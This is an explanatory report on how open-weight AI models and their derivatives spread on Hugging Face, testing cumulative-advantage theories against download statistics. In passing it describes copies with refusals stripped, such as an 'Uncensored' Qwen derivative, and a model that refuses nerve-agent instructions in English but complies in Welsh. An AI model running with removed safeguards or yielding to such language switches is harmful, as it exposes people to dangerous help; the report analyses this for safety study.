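# Cumulative advantage in open-weight AI: does popularity concentrate where safety fixes and unsafe fine-tunes spread?

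## What are open-weight models, and how do copies of them spread?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machine, study it, alter it and share the altered version. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests and get answers back. A developer who finds a fault in a closed model can therefore replace the model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded, because those copies are on machines the developer does not control.

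Open weights alone do not make a model open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition, also expects a developer to explain what data went into training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with that definition, and none includes the data recipe. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that public availability need not mean meaningful openness. In practice, an outsider who finds a fault in an open-weight model can train the finished model further, but usually cannot correct the original data and start again.

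Most public sharing happens on the Hugging Face Hub, where each model has its own repository, a folder of files with a public page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models there. By autumn 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960.

### One model from release to use

On 14 August 2026 the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, released Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that handles images as well as text. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026), states that Alibaba put the weights on the Hub and on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model.

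At full precision the model needs 56 GB of memory, more than ordinary graphics cards have. Repackagers are people or groups who convert other people's models, usually to a smaller size, and upload the result. One of the busiest is Unsloth. According to its guide, Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a 4-bit copy needs 16 to 19 GB and a 1-bit copy needs 7 to 8 GB. The guide also thanks the Qwen team for "day zero access", so Unsloth did not have to wait for the public release. On 19 August Unsloth moved its files to a new compression method, which it credits with 10% more accuracy at the same size. Alibaba's own repository has not changed since 14 August, according to the Hub's listing. The original developer therefore may not control when, or whether, the file that many people run is updated.

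Other people then modify the model, and software makes it easy to publish the result. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, documents a function in its training toolkit that uploads a finished model to the Hub in one call and can also write the model's page. About one in seven new repositories on the Hub in September 2026 came from software that identified itself as an AI agent, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

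Finally, users can download the files by hand from the model's page or let a program fetch them. GGUF is a file format for running models on personal computers. The page for Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF* offers commands for llama.cpp, a free program that runs GGUF files, and for the software platform Docker. It also has entries for the desktop applications LM Studio, Jan and Ollama. The llama.cpp command specifies Unsloth's repository and one 4-bit version, so a user who runs it gets Unsloth's repackaged file without having to visit Alibaba's page.

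### What each kind of derivative keeps

A derivative is a model made from another model, called its base model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation for the pages that accompany models, distinguishes four kinds of derivative: quantized copies, fine-tunes, adapters and merges. OpenCSG, another hosting site, uses the same four in its *Model Tree*.

A quantized copy stores the same parameters at lower numerical precision. Qwen3.8-27B uses 16 bits for each parameter. To make a 4-bit copy, software divides the parameters into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds each parameter to one of sixteen levels. This requires no training. The copy keeps the base model's layout. It also keeps nearly all of the model's abilities and most of its faults and safeguards, although heavy rounding can damage any of these.

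To make a fine-tune, a developer trains the base model's weights further on new data, such as legal documents or conversations in a particular style. This changes many or all of the parameters slightly. The fine-tune keeps the base model's layout and most of what the base model learned. Whether it keeps the safeguards depends on the new data and how long the training lasts.

An adapter is a small add-on file that changes the base model's behaviour without changing the base model's own file. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), works on the large tables of numbers, or matrices, that make up a model. For a matrix W, training finds two much smaller matrices, B and A, and the computer then uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. This makes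 adapters affordable for hobbyists to train and easy to share. Anyone who runs an adapter must also have the base model, and so gets any of its faults that the adapter does not mask.

A merge combines the parameters of two or more parent models, usually fine-tunes of the same base. The simplest method averages each parameter, so values of 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other become 0.4 in the merge. Merging also requires no training. A merge can inherit abilities, faults and weakened safeguards from any of its parents, in proportions that are hard to predict.

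Derivatives can have derivatives of their own, forming a family tree that starts with the first base model. Laufer and his co-authors describe one that starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members in five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct derivatives, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own, so the remaining 128 models in the tree all descend from those two.

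Every derivative except an adapter contains its own copy of the weights from when it was made. If IBM replaced the base model with a repaired version, those copies would not change. To include the repair, the makers of the two fine-tunes would have to repeat their work on the new version, and then the people who built on those fine-tunes would have to do the same.

### What the Hub records

The Hub publishes structured data for every model. According to Laufer and colleagues, the data consist of an identifier that includes the uploader's name, the creation date, the task, the software library, the numbers of downloads and likes, a score the site uses for ranking, and a set of tags. Most of the evidence on popularity and descent comes from three of these items.

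The first measure is downloads. A repository may hold dozens of files, because developers split large models into pieces and offer several formats, so counting every file request would exaggerate the number of downloads. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the server therefore counts only requests for certain "query files". The Hub keeps two totals, one for the last 30 days and one since the repository's creation, according to a post on the company's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*.

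Each repository has its own download counter, so the totals for a model and its copies can differ widely. In the autumn listing, a model named flint had about 14,000 downloads, while Unsloth's quantized copy of it had 178,000. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 117,000, while a research group's compressed version had 1.38 million. In both cases the copy had about twelve times as many downloads as the original.

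Registered users like a model by clicking a button on its page. Likes measure approval or interest, and a user can like a model without running it. Qwen3.8-27B collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise on the Hub to date. In the listing, it had 18,600 likes and 7.52 million downloads.

The base-model tag makes family trees visible. An uploader writes the name of the base model into the page's settings, or lists several names for a merge. The Hub works out which of the four relations applies, unless the uploader states it, and visitors can search for everything that descends from a given model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises developers to put quantized versions in a separate repository and link them through this tag. More than 170,000 models on the Hub are tagged as descending from Qwen models. An uploader can also fill in a field that points to a newer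 version of the same model. The Hub then shows a link on the old page, which helps people who visit the page but does little for those whose software downloads the file directly.

### Heavy tails and power laws

On Hugging Face, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, according to the company's summer 2026 report, as relayed in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values occur far more often than they would under a bell curve. Human height roughly follows a bell curve, and no adult is ten times as tall as the average, but it is not unusual for a model to have ten thousand times the typical number of downloads.

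A power law is one particular heavy-tailed shape. The share of items larger than x falls as x raised to a fixed negative power, which we can write as x<sup>−a</sup>. In practice this means that each tenfold rise in the threshold cuts the number of items above it by the same factor. Suppose a site has a million models, each with at least one download:

| Downloads, at least | Models if a = 1 | Models if a = 2 |
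|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, the most popular 1% of models get roughly two-thirds of all downloads when the exponent a is 1, but about a tenth when it is 2.

Other distributions can resemble a power law, including the lognormal, whose tail can look like one over a limited range. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. This tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together, such as a model's quality, its developer's reputation, its size and the number of rival models released that week. Even a true power law would not be enough to identify the cause, because it can arise when popularity leads to more popularity or when models differ enormously in usefulness.

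### Fixes, stripped copies and the puzzle

A safety fix is a change meant to remove a harmful behaviour or a security flaw from a released model or its files. For example, if a chat model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent in English but complies in Welsh, its developer could train it further to refuse in both languages and upload the new weights. Fixes to files are often simpler. Older weight files in pickle, a Python file format, can contain instructions that run as soon as a user loads the file. A developer can prevent this without changing the model's behaviour by uploading the same weights in safetensors, a format that stores the numbers without any executable code.

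An unsafe fine-tune is a derivative whose safeguards are weaker than the original's or missing, whether or not its maker intended that. The term also covers versions made by editing the weights directly, without further training. One example on the Hub is a quantized derivative of Qwen3.8-27B with "Heretic-Uncensored" in its name, which had 1.73 million downloads in the autumn listing. "Uncensored" is the uploader's own label. It advertises the removal of refusals as a feature but doesn't measure how the model behaves. Accidental cases carry no such label. For example, a company can weaken a model's refusals without noticing when it fine-tunes the model on harmless customer-service records.

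When more people use the same model, both its flaws and its fixes reach more of them. Suppose that 1,000 people use open-weight models and 900 of them run the same model or copies of it. A flaw in that model reaches all 900, because every copy has it from the start. A fix reaches only those who move to the corrected version. If 20% do so (the uptake), the fix protects 180 people. Now suppose the same 1,000 people are spread evenly over a hundred unrelated models. At the same uptake, a flaw in one model reaches ten people and a fix protects two. Concentration therefore multiplies both numbers by ninety without changing the ratio between them. It favours safety only if it also raises uptake, for instance because a few large repackagers rebuild their copies quickly and popular programs fetch the new files. It favours harm if the same channels and the base model's fame bring copies stripped of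 safeguards to people who would never have found them otherwise.

The first question is whether open-weight models gain users because they are already popular. This would be an example of cumulative advantage, in which past success raises the chance of further success. The sociologist Robert Merton described it among scientists in 1968, and other researchers later applied the idea to attention on sites such as Digg and YouTube. Qwen3.8-27B shows why the answer is not obvious. It was famous within days, but it also scored 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming skill, up from its predecessor's 53.5. Its 4-bit copies fit on a consumer graphics card, it came from a team that had already released more than 460 models, and popular software could download it with one command. Any of these could have attracted users even if nobody had seen its download count.

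The other question is whether concentration does more to spread fixes or to spread flaws and copies with their safeguards removed. The answer to the first question affects this one. If early popularity causes later adoption, a small lead in the first week could decide which model's flaws thousands of derivatives inherit, even when a safer model of equal quality was available. A hosting site could then change the outcome by changing what it displays. If adoption depends mostly on quality and hardware, a new ranking would change few users' choices, and safety would depend more on what the leading developers and repackagers put into their files.

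## How does attention produce cumulative advantage in peer production?

In peer production, large numbers of people supply the content of a shared site such as Wikipedia or YouTube, mostly without pay or a manager. A small group usually supplies much of it. In *Feedback loops of attention in peer production* (2009), Wu, Wilkinson and Huberman of HP Labs traced this to attention. In their account, people whose submissions get noticed keep submitting and gain followers as they do, so they get noticed more.

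This theory explains why a few contributors continue for years while most stop early, but not why one video draws more views than another. With open-weight models, the puzzle is mostly about items rather than contributors, since so many people download the same few models. Other work on peer production and on networks deals with items. Theories about contributors and theories about items need separate tests.

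### The evidence from Digg and YouTube

Digg was a news site whose users posted links to stories and voted for other people's stories with a click, called a "digg". New stories went onto an upcoming list, and those that quickly collected enough diggs moved to the front page. The researchers' Digg data run from the site's start in December 2004 to 3 January 2008 and contain 2,676,160 stories, 372,701 submitters and 59.9 million diggs. Their YouTube data run up to 1 May 2008 and contain 9,896,784 videos from 579,470 uploaders. Only 0.9% of the Digg submitters and 2.1% of the YouTube uploaders posted more than 100 times.

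Wu and colleagues assumed that people had stopped posting if they posted nothing for three months. Among the 30,157 Digg users who had posted at least five stories before stopping, more than 4% of fifth-from-last stories had reached the front page, but only 2% of last stories had. The share also declined among people with at least ten or twenty stories. On YouTube, newer videos have had less time to collect views, so the researchers compared people's final videos with all videos from the same week of 2007. Final videos were less likely to have passed 10,000 views, and a gap this consistent would rarely occur by chance (p < 0.001).

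About 96% of the fifth-from-last stories that people posted to Digg also missed the front page, yet those people kept posting. A single failure therefore cannot be what makes people stop.

Followers are the other half of the loop. Digg users could become a person's "fans" by marking them as a friend, which let them see whatever that person posted. The researchers counted every contributor's fans on 3 January 2008 and tracked the 145,081 stories that 30,341 contributors posted over the next two weeks. On average, fans rose roughly in proportion to the number of stories a person had already posted, and diggs per new story rose roughly in proportion to fans. A similar count on YouTube in February 2008, with subscribers in place of fans, showed the same pattern for 260,002 videos. *The Entropy of Attention and Popularity in YouTube Videos* (2014) cites two studies in which uploaders with more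 social ties had more popular videos. It also cites a finding that YouTube's "Related Videos" list sent most videos more viewers than search did, so a site's design also directs attention.

The researchers left four accounts out of one Digg curve because they had abnormally many fans. Three belonged to presidential campaigns and one to Digg's chief executive. Mike Gravel's campaign had 2,609 fans after three submissions, so it must have brought most of its following from outside Digg. A large AI company that joins a model-sharing site is closer to the Gravel campaign than to a hobbyist who builds an audience gradually by uploading models.

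### From growing attention to a power law

Suppose first that attention does not grow. Each submission receives a random amount of attention X from the same distribution, and a contributor continues only if X exceeds a threshold θ, so the chance of stopping, p, is the same every time. (The paper defines p as the chance that X exceeds θ, but its formula only works if p is the chance that X falls short.) The share of people who stop at exactly the k-th submission is p(1 − p)<sup>k−1</sup>, a geometric distribution. This share falls far too fast as k grows to match sites where thousands of people post more than a hundred times.

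Now let attention grow with experience, as it did in the data:

1. The k-th submission draws attention X = ckY, where c is a constant and Y is random with an average of one.
2. The contributor stops if ckY < θ, which is the same as cY/θ < 1/k.
3. Write F(x) for the probability that cY/θ is below x. The chance of stopping at the k-th submission is F(1/k). When k is large, 1/k is close to zero, and there F is roughly a straight line through the origin with some slope a. The chance of stopping is therefore about a/k.
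4. Write G(k) for the number of people still active at submission k. A share a/k of them drops out at each step, so −G′(k)/G(k) = a/k.
5. The solution is G(k) ∝ k<sup>−a</sup>, a power law with exponent a.

Take a = 1. The approximation breaks down at the very start, because a stopping chance of 1/1 would leave nobody after the first submission. A chance of 1/(k + 1) avoids this and is almost identical for large k. Half the contributors then stop after their first submission, a third of the remainder after their second, a quarter after their third, and the share who reach submission k is exactly 1/k. Here is how 1,000 contributors would fare, next to 1,000 whose chance of stopping stays at 20%:

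| Submission reached | Chance of stopping falls as 1/(k + 1) | Chance of stopping stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 800 |
| 5 | 200 | 410 |
| 10 | 100 | 134 |
| 20 | 50 | 14 |
| 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 |

Step 3 requires that even experienced contributors get almost no attention often enough for F to have a positive slope at zero. If attention followed a lognormal distribution and the threshold were fixed, F would be flat at zero. The chance of stopping would then fall so quickly that some contributors would never stop, and the power law would disappear. So the power law depends on how often contributors get almost no attention, as well as on how attention grows.

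### Reinforcement or lasting differences?

The same table can arise without feedback. Suppose each contributor has a fixed probability p of stopping after each submission, and that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across contributors. People with a high p tend to leave early, so those who remain are increasingly persistent. The share who reach submission k is the average of (1 − p)<sup>k−1</sup> over all values of p, which is again exactly 1/k. If the persistent people also always drew more attention, average attention will rise with submission number because the others have left. Both explanations can produce the power law and the rising average, so neither pattern is enough to distinguish between them.

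A better test follows the same people over time. Huberman, Romero and Wu (2008), in *Crowdsourcing, Attention and Productivity*, split each YouTube uploader's history into two-week periods and kept the periods with at least one upload. On average, more views in one period went with more uploads in the next. Uploaders with 10 to 19 active periods posted 0.15 more videos after a period with views above their own median, and those with 40 to 70 posted 0.26 more. Among uploaders with two to nine active periods, the difference was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero. But these newer uploaders posted 0.59 more videos after periods with views above the site-wide average of 10,000.

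Huberman and colleagues caution that correlation does not establish cause, so they also ran a Granger test, which measures whether past values of one series help predict another. Views helped predict uploads (p = 0.01), but uploads did not help predict views (p = 0.61). However, the data contain only each video's final view count on 30 April 2008, so the "attention" credited to one period includes views that came after the next upload. This makes the test less reliable because it depends on the order of events. Another factor, such as growing skill or a subject coming into fashion, could also increase both views and uploads.

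Another analysis of the same data fits the loop less well. Wu and Huberman (2009), in *Persistence and Success in the Attention Economy*, counted a video as a success if it ranked in the top 1% of its week. Among uploaders who had not yet had a success, the chance of getting one fell with every further upload. Someone prepared to post 100 videos had a 22.6% chance of at least one success, compared with 63.4% if each video had an independent 1% chance. Part of the decline is selection, since the most appealing uploaders succeed early and leave the group. But Wu and Huberman report that differences in ability would not make the decline so steep, and the success rate fell with experience even as viewers' ratings rose. They suggest that novelty wears off, but say they have no definite answer. If followers give each new video a steady, moderate audience, average views can rise while hits become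 rarer. Followers would then keep a contributor posting without making any one video a hit.

### How general is the pattern?

*Strong regularities in online peer production* (Wilkinson, 2008) examined hundreds of millions of contributions to four systems. In all four, a person's chance of stopping varied inversely with the number of contributions they had made. The number of contributions per person therefore follows a power law, and its exponent is proportional to the effort a contribution takes. Where contributing is easy, the exponent is small and more people go on to make hundreds of contributions.

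Early studies of wikis also supported the power law. Stuckman and Purtilo studied 151 wikis outside Wikipedia and reported power-law fits. Tenorio, Arroyo and Hassan (2022) reached a different conclusion in a much larger re-analysis, *Participation in wiki communities*, published in PeerJ Computer Science. They counted each person's edits on all 6,676 wikis on the hosting site Fandom that had at least 100 registered contributors. They could not rule out a power law for 83% of the wikis. But when they compared it with four other distributions, it was not the clear best fit for any wiki, and at least one alternative fit better in 42% of them. A truncated power law, which follows a power law at first and then drops off faster, fit worse than an alternative in fewer than 3%.

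In terms of the attention model, truncation means that the chance of stopping falls at first and then levels off. Tenorio and colleagues mention burnout as one possible reason, and nobody has unlimited hours to edit. Their data pool each wiki's whole history and come from one site, so they do not refute the findings for Digg or YouTube. They do suggest that the loop has a ceiling. (How to test for a power law at all becomes important with download counts.)

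### When the items themselves grow

The number of edits to a Wikipedia article is a closer parallel to the downloads of a model, since it belongs to an item. In 2007 Wilkinson and Huberman, in *Assessing the value of cooperation in Wikipedia*, proposed the rule "edits beget edits". In any short interval, an article with n edits gains

Δn = (g + ξ)n

more, where g is an average growth rate and ξ is a random term that averages zero. If g is 5%, an article with 100 edits gains about five while an article with ten gains about half an edit. Repeated multiplication by random factors produces a lognormal distribution among articles of the same age, and both the mean and the variance of the logarithm grow steadily as the articles get older.

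They tested this on 50 million edits to 1.48 million English-language articles, which they sorted into 3,688 groups by creation date. The model fit well, with p-values above 0.5 for 50.9% of the groups, close to the half expected if the model were correct. Wilkinson later found the same lognormal pattern, by topic, in all four systems he studied.

The variance of the logarithm of edit counts widened with article age, which favours the random-growth rule over an explanation based on Wikipedia's exponential growth. An article with a fixed share of an exponentially growing crowd of editors would also gain edits in proportion to its past total, but the ratios between articles of the same age would then stay fixed. The role of quality is harder to settle. The 1,211 articles that Wikipedia's community had chosen as its best had more edits than others of similar age and Google ranking, but Wilkinson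 and Huberman think that edits improve articles and that good articles also attract edits. They call separating the two effects in aggregate "most likely impossible".

Mixing articles of different ages changes the shape of the distribution. If a site grows exponentially for long enough, the combined distribution approaches a power law, though Wikipedia had not reached that point by 2006. The same process can therefore produce a distribution that looks lognormal among models from a single month and closer to a power law across a whole site.

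### Preferential attachment

Theories of this kind long predate the web. Simon (1955), in *On a class of skew distribution functions*, noticed the same skewed distribution in word frequencies, scientists' publication counts, city populations, incomes and the number of species per genus. He conjectured that these phenomena shared only an underlying probability mechanism.

In 1976, 33 years before the Digg study, Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, described a simple form of the mechanism in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*. A player draws from an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Drawing red counts as a success, and the player puts the ball back with another red one. Drawing black ends the game. After n successes, the chance of stopping on the next draw is 1/(n + 2), so out of N urns, N/(n + 1) produce at least n successes.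 This is the a = 1 column of the table.

Price also applied the idea to citations, with each paper gaining new ones in proportion to those it already had. He estimated that each citation leads to only about 0.07 new ones a year, so a paper needs about 14 before it can expect one more per year. That is too slow to explain how any paper becomes famous. He concluded that other scientists judge a paper soon after publication, and that the resulting burst of citations probably sets most of its later history. In his account, a paper's quality can determine whether it gets the early lead that cumulative advantage preserves.

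The version that most researchers now use comes from the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert. In 1999 Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, described a network that grows one node at a time, in which each newcomer links to existing nodes by preferential attachment. The probability that a new link goes to node i is

Π(i) = k<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> k<sub>j</sub>,

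where k<sub>i</sub> is the number of links node i already has and the sum runs over all nodes. If three base models had 60, 30 and 10 derivatives, the next derivative would come from them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The number of nodes with exactly k links then falls as k<sup>−3</sup>, so the share with more than k links falls as k<sup>−2</sup>. When Barabási and Albert let newcomers choose at random instead, the tail became exponential and very popular nodes all but vanished. When they stopped adding nodes, the power law did not last.

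The standard rule fits the Hub poorly in two ways. Under the rule, links grow with the square root of age, so a node that joined when the network had 1,000 members ends up with about ten times as many as one that joined at 100,000. Yet Qwen3.8-27B collected likes faster than any earlier model on the Hub. A newcomer can do that only if something besides accumulated popularity attracts likes, which is why later theories add fitness and ageing. The rule also predicts too little concentration. It gives the top 1.5% of nodes less than a third of the links that newcomers make, while the top 1.5% of repositories on the Hub have nearly all the downloads.

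According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), researchers often take a power law in a network as evidence of preferential attachment. The review adds that networks that grow this way differ in other ways from random networks with the same distribution of links. The order in which links arrive can therefore reveal more than the final totals, and the Hub records a creation date for every model.

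### What the theory predicts for open-weight models

The parts of the attention loop have counterparts on the Hub:

| | Digg | YouTube | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | submitter | uploader | uploader |
| Contribution | story | video | release of a model or derivative |
| Attention | diggs | views | likes and, less directly, downloads |
| Followers | fans | subscribers | followers of the account |

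The comparison with peer production fits hobbyists and small repackagers best. A company such as Alibaba releases models for business reasons and will not stop releasing them because one gets few likes. A lack of likes does not stop software agents from uploading either, so a test should exclude their uploads. Likes are a better measure of attention than downloads, because a program can fetch the same file many times without anyone looking at the model's page.

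If the attention loop holds for uploaders, the data should show that:

- The chance that an uploader stops falls roughly as a/k with the number of releases k. A chance that stays level would count against the loop. A falling one would be weak support, since lasting differences between uploaders produce it too.
- The last release before a long silence drew fewer likes than other releases of the same kind from the same week.
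- Likes per release rise within each uploader's own record. If they rise only in the average across uploaders, dropout is the likelier cause.
- Among models of similar size and test scores, the number of followers on the day before release predicts likes in the first week.
- The exponent is smallest for quantized copies, which take little effort, larger for fine-tunes, and largest for models that a developer trains from scratch.

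If popularity also feeds on itself among models, then:

- A base model with twice as many derivatives as another gains about twice as many new ones the following month, even when the two match in age, size, licence and test scores. If the advantage disappears once the models match, quality and convenience explain it.
- Among models from the same month, the variance in the logarithm of total downloads keeps widening as they age. If the first weeks fix the ratios between them and those ratios then hold, the models' initial differences matter more than later feedback.
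- A higher displayed count of likes or downloads brings in more users when the model itself is unchanged. Past records cannot settle this one, because popular models usually differ from unpopular ones in other ways; it takes an experiment on social influence.

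## How concentrated are downloads, and do they follow a power law?

In the summer 2026 figures, 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000 of the 2.96 million models then on the Hub, received 99.2% of downloads. According to 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, had already found a similar imbalance among 348,181 models on the Hub. In their data, 1% of models accounted for 99% of downloads, and more than 70% had none. The Hub has since grown more than eightfold, and the percentages have hardly changed. But 1% of the earlier total was about 3,500 models, so if the two counts are comparable, the number of models that account for nearly all downloads has grown more than tenfold.

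Percentages like these also depend on how many unused repositories a site contains. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) reports about 2 million new repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026. If people upload another million models that nobody uses, the top 1.5% becomes a larger group and its share of downloads rises, even though users' choices haven't changed.

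### Two measures of concentration

Economists have two standard measures of concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>,

where s<sub>i</sub> is the share of downloads that goes to model i. It runs from near zero, when many models have tiny shares, to 1, when one model has everything. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized models that would be just as concentrated.

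The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole list. It is the average difference in downloads between all pairs of models, divided by twice the mean. It is 0 if every model has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if one model out of many has them all.

Suppose four models have 70, 10, 10 and 10 downloads. The HHI is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, about what it would be if two models split the downloads equally. The Gini coefficient is 0.45. Adding 96 models with no downloads leaves the HHI at 0.52 but raises the Gini coefficient to 0.98. On a site full of unused repositories, the Gini coefficient will be close to 1 however downloads are split among the leading models, so the HHI is the better guide to whether a few models dominate.

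### The fall and rise of concentration

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the trend. It uses Hugging Face's internal records of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. It excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the Hub. These models account for 97.6% of all downloads, 2.2 billion in total.

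To get closer to real use, they counted at most one download per user per model per day. In their main analysis, they also counted only downloads of models less than a year old at the time, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using. They call this one-year limit a rolling window.

With these rules, concentration fell from 2022, most steeply in early 2024, and began to rise again in 2025. The pattern is the same for models, developers and countries:

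- **Models.** The HHI and the share of the ten most downloaded models both fell, then turned upwards in 2025.
- **Developers.** Before late 2022 the top 100 developers had more than 90% of downloads, and Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60%. The share of developers outside the top twenty then grew from about 20% to more than 50%. In the year to August 2025, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, had 14% between them.
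- **Countries.** The United States had over 60% of downloads before late 2022. Among models released in the year to August 2025 it had 15.8%, just behind China's 17.1%.

Longpre and colleagues attribute the fall in concentration to Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, which thousands of hobbyists adapted to their artistic styles. They think concentration may move in cycles, with downloads spreading out after a new technology arrives and then gathering around the next leaders.

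Most of the index values appear only in charts, but the text gives 2021 starting values of "around 0.3 and 0.6" for countries and developers respectively. These are almost certainly swapped. Grouping developers into countries cannot lower the HHI, because the square of a sum of shares is at least as large as the sum of their squares. An HHI of 0.6 for developers would also require one developer to have at least 60% of downloads, as much as the top three had together at their peak.

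The study's ranking of models released in the year to August 2025 gives rough estimates of more recent values. The top ten models had 13.2% of downloads, and no other model had more than 0.8%. The HHI for models must therefore be below 0.01, less concentrated than a hundred models with equal shares. For the accounts that uploaded the models, the same method gives about 0.05, equivalent to roughly twenty accounts with equal shares. Almost all downloads go to a tiny percentage of repositories, but that percentage includes a great many models, and no single one dominates by this measure. A flaw in the most popular new model would have reached about 3% of these downloads directly. It could reach many more through derivatives, which this calculation treats as separate models.

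A later revision of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeats the analysis with a six-month window instead of a one-year window, and again with no window, and reports the same fall and renewed rise in concentration. This is reassuring because Hugging Face did not record creation dates before 2022, so nobody can apply the one-year window exactly to older models. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, ties for first place in the ranking for the whole period even though only a model's first year is supposed to count. If the older models all received a creation date in 2022, they would have dropped out of the data together a year later, which would make concentration appear to fall.

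The window also dates models by when their repository was created. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 but ranks second among models "created" in the year to August 2025, so this entry must be a later upload of the same model.

The country figures are the weakest of the three. Models uploaded by unaffiliated users and international online groups account for 57.6% of recent downloads, and the study does not assign either group to a country. The whole series also ends in August 2025, so it cannot show whether the rise continued.

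The window also makes cumulative advantage harder to detect. It removes any advantage a model has built up over more than a year, which is where a slow rich-get-richer process would be easiest to see. The version without a window keeps that advantage but mixes it with automated downloads.

### What a download count includes and leaves out

The query files that the Hub counts are often just a small settings file called config.json, so the count can rise without anyone fetching the weights. According to a reply in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, the Hub also counts HEAD requests, in which a program asks for information about a file without fetching it. A program that keeps a local copy, or cache, can therefore add to the count each time it checks for a newer version, but it adds nothing when it runs offline from that copy.

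Automated tests also inflate the count. vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, has a system that tests every change to its code. Longpre and colleagues found that this system downloads OPT-125M, a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. In an older forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a Hugging Face employee confirmed that the company's hosted service for trying out models also raised the count at the time.

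The count can also understate use. A company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand of its own machines, which the Hub records as one download. The Hub doesn't count downloads from ModelScope or other hosts. According to an answer in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, even a popular model can show zero downloads when users' software fetches only the weights and never requests a file that the Hub counts.

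Counting each user once a day removes some of the inflation, though a script that runs every morning still adds 365 downloads a year. The inflation appears to be large. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model that turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare passages by meaning. Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion for all models over five years. Even the statistics that Hugging Face gives publishers include repeat downloads by the same user, unless the publisher pays for more detailed logs.

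The totals are also hard to reconcile. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025, but the summer 2026 figures imply only about 426,000. Lifetime downloads should not fall, and people are unlikely to have deleted half of all the models in use, so the two figures almost certainly used different counting rules.

Hugging Face's lifetime download counts have fallen at least once. Between 8 and 13 June 2026, the total for Qwen3.5-4B fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, and the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10.4%. The person who noticed had been saving the totals every day to estimate daily downloads from the differences. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue and that the team was working on it, but did not give a cause. Testing whether popular models grow faster requires this kind of daily record, and a 10% drop could easily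 be larger than the effect being measured.

### The ranking changes with the rule

With so many ways to count, there is no single list of the most popular models:

| What is counted | Period | Near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 figures, models of any age | January to July 2026 | all-MiniLM-L6-v2; no model released in 2026 is in the top 25 |
| One download per user per day, in a model's first year | June 2020 to August 2025 | adetailer, a set of detectors for retouching generated images, and BERT, with 2.9% each |
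| The same, only for models created in the period | August 2024 to August 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, with 2.8% |

The first row describes what software fetches every day, so a security team looking for the files on the most machines would start there. The third row is closer to what people have recently chosen, so it is more useful for studying how new models gain users.

Developers' rankings depend on who gets credit for a derivative. If credit goes to the uploader, the leader for the year to August 2025 is lmstudio-community, a repackager, with 16.4%. Longpre and colleagues also trace base-model tags back to the first ancestor and credit its developer. A download of Unsloth's copy of Qwen3.8-27B would then count for Alibaba. For a merge, all the credit goes to whichever parent the uploader listed first. If the uploader listed no parent, the credit stays with the uploader.

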